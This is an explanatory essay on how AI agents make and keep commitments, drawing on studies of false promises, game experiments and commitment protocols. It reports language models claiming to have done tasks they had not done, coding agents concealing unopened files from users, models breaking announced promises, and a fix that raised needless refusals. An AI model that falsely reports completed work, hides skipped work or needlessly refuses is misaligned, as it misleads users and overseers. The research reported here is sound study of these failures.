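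Tang and colleagues tested four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, giving them no tools and no information about their situation. The models made an empty commitment in 37.2% of replies, and in another 8.7% they claimed to have already done something they hadn't, as in "Done! Reminder set." The combined failure rate was 45.9%, ranging from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 to 59.7% for Ministral 3. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of replies and usually told the user that it couldn't do what they asked. GPT-6.1 Sol also labelled every reply in the study, including its own.

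The 45.9% figure depends on the mix of requests. Across a general assistant and a customer-support agent, the open models failed on 82.0% of requests to remember something but 18.8% of requests to monitor an event. They failed on 26.2% of requests taken from real voice-assistant commands and 51.7% of those the researchers wrote from templates. The automatic checker also flagged some replies that human readers considered acceptable. After discounting all such cases, Tang and colleagues still put the failure rate at 31.5% or more.

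Empty commitments were much rarer in chat logs from 2023 and 2024, when assistants had no tools. After a human check, Tang and colleagues estimate a rate of about 0.4 per 1,000 replies. The rate was low because few users asked for anything to happen later, but more are likely to ask as companies advertise assistants that can follow up on tasks.

When the prompt made the model a customer-support agent with no tools, 27.3% of its promises were that a colleague or a team would act, compared with 1.3% when it was a general assistant. On Singh's account, one agent can't commit another without its agreement, so these promises don't oblige the colleague or team to act.

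### Promises without the tool call

An assistant with a scheduler can set a reminder, but it has to do so before its turn ends. If it says "I'll remind you at 9 am" without calling the scheduler, no reminder will arrive. Tang and colleagues call such a promise *unanchored*. It differs from an empty commitment because the assistant could have kept it.

With a scheduler available, the open models' overall failure rate was 14.8%. Of the promises that needed a tool call, 7.6% lacked one. That figure excludes replies that mainly asked for a missing detail, such as the time of the reminder. GPT-6.1 Sol omitted a needed tool call for only 1.2% of its promises, too few to rule out a true rate of zero. It often asked a question before acting, and it called the scheduler to meet the request in only 34.8% of its replies.

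Tang and colleagues tried three fixes on the open models. The simplest was to state the facts in the prompt, for example that the assistant runs only when the user writes. The second, a *capability card*, also instructed the assistant to call the right tool immediately or say that it couldn't help. For the third, they ran the checker on each finished reply and had the model rewrite any that failed.

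A fix could eliminate empty promises by making the assistant refuse everything, so the last column of this table shows how often the assistant refused a request it could have met.

| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Facts in the prompt | 25.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Capability card | 5.3% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
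| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

Stating the facts helped a lot when the assistant had no tools, but not when it had a scheduler. The capability card more than doubled the rate of needless refusals. That may be acceptable for tasks like medicine reminders, because a user who is refused knows to set an alarm instead of waiting on an empty promise.

Checking and rewriting gave the best results in the table, but it doesn't set any reminders because the rewriting step leaves the tool calls unchanged. It can only replace a false promise with a statement that the assistant hasn't arranged anything. The user gets a reminder only if the model calls the scheduler.

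### Temptation, ability and the missing experiment

Frontier models can also fail to do work they are able to do. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports on 12 frontier agents asked to review collections of code or documents. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four fifths of those it didn't tell the user. In the runs with these misleading reports, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file. GPT-6.1 Sol's low rate of empty commitments therefore doesn't guarantee that frontier agents will finish what they take on.

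We can predict little about how an agent will behave in one setting from its record in another. Claude kept every announcement in Weakest Link and broke most of them in the Volunteer's Dilemma. A safeguard against one kind of failure may also do nothing about another. A checker can detect an empty commitment by comparing the reply with the agent's tools, but it can't detect from a public announcement that a diner privately intends to order the expensive dish. The next section covers contracts that penalise a breach, which address that problem.

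None of these experiments tests an ordinary promise, in which an agent commits to something it can do, a particular person relies on it, and a better offer then comes along. The games included the temptation but no clear promise. Tang and colleagues looked only at single replies, and in the chat experiment by Wei and colleagues the assistant had nothing to gain by breaking its promise. In the game experiments, researchers also always told the models to maximise their payout and never told them that announcements were binding. Changing either condition would be easy and might alter the results considerably.

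The earlier case of the seller who gets a better offer for the van on Thursday would make a suitable test. Researchers could vary the size of the offer, whether the buyer would find out, and whether the buyer had already made plans around the parcel. They could then record whether the agent delivers the parcel, asks the buyer to release it from the promise, warns the buyer, or takes the better job without telling the buyer.

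## How can designers make commitments reliable and leave agents free to choose?

Designers who need agents to keep their promises have four main approaches, which they can combine.

| Approach | What the other side can rely on | What the agent can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Regimentation: the system blocks any breach | Performance, as far as the system controls it | How to perform, within the permitted actions |
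| Commitment protocols: messages have agreed meanings | Knowing who owes what and who has failed | How to perform, and whether to |
| Promise theory: agents promise their own behaviour and live by their reputations | Each agent's record | What to promise, how to perform, and whether to |
| Sanctions: a breach costs the agent something | Performance, if a breach costs more than it gains | How to perform, and whether to pay the price |

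### Ruling out breaches

Suppose one company writes the programs for a buyer, a seller and a courier. The company can make the seller's program reserve a parcel as soon as it promises delivery, and block every other use of that parcel. The buyer then doesn't need to trust the seller. Singh calls this regimentation, a term he takes from the computer scientists Jones and Sergot.

Singh describes an engineer who plans a system of three agents, gives them goals that suit their commitments, and makes sure they comply. He accepts that this may work when one engineer builds a whole cooperative system, but it doesn't work when the agents belong to different owners. In that case, a modeller defines what the messages between agents mean, a designer builds each agent, and the agent and its users decide how it behaves. The modeller controls only the first of these decisions and so can't rule out a breach.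 Singh adds that regimentation, which makes breaches impossible, generally makes commitments redundant, because nobody needs a record of who owes delivery if no agent can fail to deliver.

A marketplace can regiment whatever it handles itself, although Singh is right that it can't do this to a stranger's program. For example, it can hold the buyer's money until the courier reports a delivery. The seller can still keep the parcel, but then won't be paid. Unlike a program equilibrium, this doesn't require the marketplace to read the seller's code.

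### Messages that create commitments

A commitment protocol specifies a set of messages and how each one affects the parties' commitments. Older protocols specify only the order of the messages. A message's meaning in a commitment protocol comes from a community's conventions, so the same words can mean different things in different communities. Singh points out that a stockbroker's price quote only reports the last known price, while a merchant's is usually an offer to sell. An offer between businesses may stay open for 30 days, while an airline's offer to a passenger may stay open for a minute.

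In *From Intentions to Social Commitments*, Dalpiaz, Chopra and colleagues give the example of Barbara, who commits to delivering her phone to Alice if Alice pays for it. The table below traces a longer version of this sale, with deadlines and a courier.

| Step | Effect on the commitments | What the agents can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Barbara offers the phone | Barbara owes delivery by Friday if Alice pays by Wednesday | Alice may ignore the offer and let it expire |
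| Alice accepts | Alice owes payment by Wednesday | Alice chooses when to pay and where to find the money |
| Alice pays on Tuesday | Alice has discharged her commitment, and Barbara now owes delivery unconditionally | Barbara may take the phone to Alice herself or send it |
| Barbara hires a courier | The courier owes Barbara the delivery, and Barbara still owes it to Alice | The courier chooses the vehicle and the route |
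| The phone arrives on Thursday | The delivery discharges both remaining commitments | Nobody owes anything further |

Under Singh's test, an agent complies if it never ends up as the debtor of a commitment that is detached but not discharged. If Alice ignores the offer, she and Barbara have both complied. If the courier loses the phone, the courier has failed Barbara, and Barbara has failed Alice. Anyone who can see the messages and the delivery can apply this test.

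The protocol also lets Barbara send the phone before the money arrives, which would be an error in a protocol with a fixed order of steps. Designers can convert a commitment protocol into a fixed set of states and transitions so programs that can't reason about commitments can follow it. Singh warns that this removes some of the flexibility.

Barbara fails the test if she cancels after Alice has paid, whatever her reason, so a designer who wants to allow some withdrawals has to write those exceptions into the commitment.

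Singh reports that when computer scientists first encounter commitments, they immediately ask how to guarantee that agents will keep them. He calls the question misguided, because agents can misbehave just as easily when nobody has modelled their commitments. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the model causes the problem, but a protocol only shows that Barbara has failed to deliver Alice's phone; it does not make her deliver it.

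Whether an agent keeps a commitment may depend on a single number in its private settings. Dalpiaz and colleagues describe a program that acts for Jim, a fire chief. Jim plans to fight a fire with a water tanker, and has committed to the fire brigade that he will use one if the tanker service is paid for. The tanker's operator then warns him of a traffic jam. The program considers two other plans and adds up the cost of starting each one and of undoing whatever the old plan no longer needs:

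- Using a hydrant costs 6 + 15 to set up and 8 + 0 + 20 to undo the old plan, a total of 49.
- Hiring a second tanker costs 31 to set up and 20 to release the first one, a total of 51.

The program chooses the hydrant and cancels Jim's commitment to the brigade. The 0 in the first sum is the penalty it assigns to cancelling. If that penalty were above 2, the program would have hired the second tanker and kept the commitment. The brigade can see that Jim is committed, but it can't see what penalty his program assigns to cancelling.

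### Promising one's own behaviour

Mark Burgess developed promise theory to manage computer networks. It treats every component of a system as autonomous and explains all cooperation by the promises components make about their own behaviour. For example, a marketplace can promise to refund a buyer, but only the seller can promise to send the parcel. A seller that relies on a courier first needs a promise from the courier.

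Bergstra and Burgess (2008), in *A static Theory of Promises*, define a promise as an apparent intention that an agent has made known to at least one other agent. They say "apparent" because the agent may be lying. A false promise is still a promise, but the agent making it also has a hidden, incompatible intention. They extend the idea to equipment, so the coloured bands that mark a resistor as 500 ohms to within 5% also count as a promise.

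After a disappointment, the other agents have less trust in the agent that made the promise. They don't need to find out what went wrong, which suits customers who can't see a manufacturer's test results. Each agent judges for itself whether the promise was kept, so two observers may disagree, and the theory doesn't require a marketplace or court to settle the matter. An agent may also withdraw a promise by making a later one that conflicts with it. Agents therefore have a lot of freedom, but others can rely on them only as far as their records justify.

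Bergstra and Burgess think that obligations imposed from outside are "far from being a reliable tool for ensuring compliance". They argue that lawmakers can't know whether an agent has taken on an obligation, and would do better to get a promise from the agent and persuade it to adopt the intention as its own. They also argue that obligations come from many sources and may conflict. To resolve a conflict, an agent would have to negotiate with every source, whereas it can check its own promises against one another because it made them all.

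### The case for sanctions

The first of these arguments also counts against promises. If an agent can make a promise while intending to do something incompatible with it, lawmakers who obtain the promise still don't know what the agent plans to do. A sanction can work without that knowledge. In the earlier trust game, any fine above 1 gave the seller a reason to share, whatever it had intended when it took the money.

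Lost trust is a kind of sanction, but it deters only agents that expect others to recognise them later. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that people can start and stop AI agents at will, so they may lack the stable reputation that long-term cooperation requires. Lost trust also does nothing for the first victim. A buyer who leaves a bad review warns others but still bears the loss, and a penalty paid to that buyer would cover at least part of it.

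The argument about conflicting obligations is stronger. If one authority fines a courier for arriving late and another fines it for driving fast enough to arrive on time, larger fines won't make it comply with both. Sanctions work best when they apply to actions the agent has agreed to and can control. A designer can use both approaches by first obtaining a promise and then attaching a penalty that the agent has also accepted.

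### Contracts in code and in ordinary language

Wyse and colleagues tested whether enforceable contracts help language models cooperate. Two copies of the same model play on a board of 16 squares, each trying to cross from one corner to the opposite one. A player must give up a red chip to enter a red square and a blue chip to enter a blue one. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue chips, so each may need the other's help. A player who finishes gets 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't finish gets nothing.

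In the main version, players can't hand over chips in advance. They can only promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, and nothing enforces these promises. Six models played on 80 boards. On average, they failed to make 32% of the promised payments when due. The rate ranged from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some of these failures may be innocent, since the figure includes players who had run out of chips.

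Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the game:

- In a *code contract for squares*, the players agree who will pay for which squares. A judge model turns the agreement into structured data, both players approve it, and the program makes the payments automatically. A player who can't pay scores zero.
- In a *natural-language contract for squares*, the players negotiate in the same way, but their conversation itself serves as the contract. The judge model rereads it at every turn to decide whether it covers the next move.
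- In a *code contract for points*, each player agrees to give the other up to 20 points on reaching the goal.

| | No contract | Code, squares | Natural language, squares | Code, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the best possible joint score | 77% | 89% | 75% | 78% |
| Games in which both players finished | 60% | 79% | 57% | 62% |
| Promises outside the contract that failed | 32% | 29% | 33% | 30% |

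The code contract for squares worked best. Players made 38% fewer promises under it because the program handled many of the payments, so they depended less on trust. They broke their remaining promises about as often as they did without the contract.

Natural-language contracts were most harmful on boards where neither player could finish alone. Both players finished in 46% of those games with a natural-language contract, 61% without a contract, and 79% with the code contract for squares. The judge made only three errors in 1,155 approved moves, too few to explain the gap. The agreements were no worse either, since both kinds of contract for squares covered about 2.6 squares per game. Players needed four in total, so they still had to make further deals, but they proposed only 1.4 per game with natural-language contracts, compared with 3.0 with code. When a model turned down a deal, it cited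 the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time under natural-language contracts and 74% under code. The models seem to have treated an incomplete agreement as if it were complete.

On boards where only one player needed help, the code contract for squares raised that player's average score by 68% but did not significantly raise the stronger player's.

The players faced no disruptions such as floods or late suppliers and could foresee every event that mattered, so the experiment doesn't show that code is better in general. Wyse and colleagues accept that code contracts may do less well where people can't foresee every outcome.

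### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of supporting cooperation. Six models played four games in which selfish players do badly, including a prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, and each model met every other. The researchers told the models to maximise their own points and tested these mechanisms:

- *Repetition*: the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round, and can see the last three rounds.
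- *Reputation*: players change partners each round and see the new partner's recent history. In a fuller version, they also see the histories of that partner's earlier partners.
- *Mediation*: players may let a mediator choose for them. Everyone knows its rule in advance, which can depend on who else has delegated.
- *Contracts*: players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts, and then voted on them. None of the mechanisms removes an option from the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector transfer 1.5 to the other player. Against a cooperator, defecting now gives 1.5 and cooperating gives 2. Against a defector,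 cooperating now gives 1.5 and defecting gives 1. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does, although either player can still defect.

The next table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. They could not run this simulation for reputation.

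| Mechanism | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | not available |
| Reputation, fuller histories | 0.23 | not available |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among selfish players, although universal defection is also an equilibrium. In practice, reputation was by far the least effective, and giving the models more history made it even less effective. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history, so a good record brought little reward. This is evidence against relying on reputation alone, although newer models may use records better. It isn't a direct test of promise theory, because the players made no promises.

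Contracts gave the highest average payoff but divided the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would get from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues attribute the gap partly to Claude sometimes being too nice. A firm that lets its agent negotiate contracts therefore has to check both the terms and whether the other side keeps them.

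### Telling a model that its counterpart is bound

In CoopEval, the program made the payments, whereas *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a model only reads that a commitment exists. Its 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, such as an arms race or a dispute over safety standards, each have the structure of a simple two-player game. Without any added text, the six models in this part of the study reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 62% of the time.

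Cobben and colleagues then added a few sentences to each scenario. In one version, the model read that the other party had signed a binding legal agreement to take a certain action, with independent monitoring and large penalties. On average, this raised the success rate by only 3 percentage points. In scenarios based on Chicken, however, the share that ended in a crash, with both sides refusing to give way, rose from 6% to 38%. A non-binding message that the other party intended to give way raised that share to 26%.

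The models' choices make sense, because going straight gives the best outcome against a driver who is certain to swerve. But each model read that the *other* was bound, when neither was. A real contract of this kind would have made one driver swerve and prevented the crash. The result is therefore a reason not to give both parties unenforced assurances, rather than evidence against binding contracts.

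The largest gain, 31 percentage points, came from the trusted mediator text, in which the model read that an independent expert had privately recommended the cooperative action. The mediator in CoopEval instead acts on behalf of the players who delegate to it. Here the model only had to follow advice, so the gain may reflect deference to experts more than an effect of mediation.

### Designing a purchasing agent

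Suppose a firm sells pumps to factories. Its purchasing agent, a program built on a language model, orders pumps from suppliers and promises delivery dates to customers. The firm has to decide what the agent may promise, how it may withdraw a promise, who checks its promises, and what happens when it breaks one.

**Outcomes or actions.** A promised outcome, such as "the pump will be at your factory by Friday", leaves the agent free to choose a supplier and a carrier, and puts the risk of bad luck on the firm. A promised action puts that risk on the customer. In Singh's example, a nurse whose patient collapses with apparent heart failure has done the right thing by giving the specified dose of the recommended drug, even if the patient dies. The pump agent should promise outcomes for pumps in stock, since customers want a pump and can see whether it has arrived. If a supplier still has to build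 the pump, the agent could promise to order it today and to pass on the supplier's date within an hour. It should avoid promising anything a customer can't check, such as that the pump is the oldest in the warehouse.

Regimentation is suitable at this point because the firm controls its own agent. The firm's software can block any message that promises a date unless the stock records or a supplier's commitment support that date. This would also catch promises the agent has no means of keeping. The firm doesn't need to regiment the delivery itself, where the agent may have to improvise.

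The firm might let the agent cancel a sale if its supplier has cancelled, provided that the agent tells the customer the same day and returns the money. If the agent wants to sell the pump to someone who will pay more, it should first have to pay the original customer a decommitment penalty that covers the likely loss. If the pump keeps a hospital running, the firm should not let the agent pay to cancel. The firm also has to enter these costs in the agent's planning software, or the agent may drop customers as easily as Jim's program dropped the fire brigade.

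**Monitoring.** The agent can keep a ledger of its promises, but it should close an entry only when the carrier's record shows delivery, so that it doesn't judge its own performance. A person or an independent marketplace should settle disputes about whether a pump works properly. The judge model in the board game was accurate, but it only had to decide which squares an agreement covered. The agent should also check for problems before the deadline. Dalpiaz and colleagues distinguish threatened commitments from violated ones. If a supplier reports a delay on Wednesday, the agent still has two days to find another pump.

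After a breach, the customer should come first. A marketplace could hold a deposit from the firm and pay compensation automatically when the delivery record shows that a pump is late. The agent should still deliver the pump if the customer can use it. The firm has to pay because the agent has no money of its own, and paying gives the firm a reason to correct the agent. Broken promises should also count against the firm's record, because the firm could otherwise replace the agent with a new copy and start with a clean history. After several breaches, the firm could require an employee to approve every delivery date the agent offers.

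The penalty shouldn't be so heavy that the agent stops making useful promises. In the board game, a player who couldn't make one agreed payment lost its whole score. A firm facing a penalty like that would quote dates weeks later than it expected to need, making it harder for its customers to plan.

Suppose an agent has promised a factory a pump by Friday, and its supplier cancels on Wednesday. Under these rules, the agent may buy a pump elsewhere at a higher price, ask the factory to accept Monday instead, or cancel the order and refund the money. It may not conceal the problem until Friday or mark the order as delivered.
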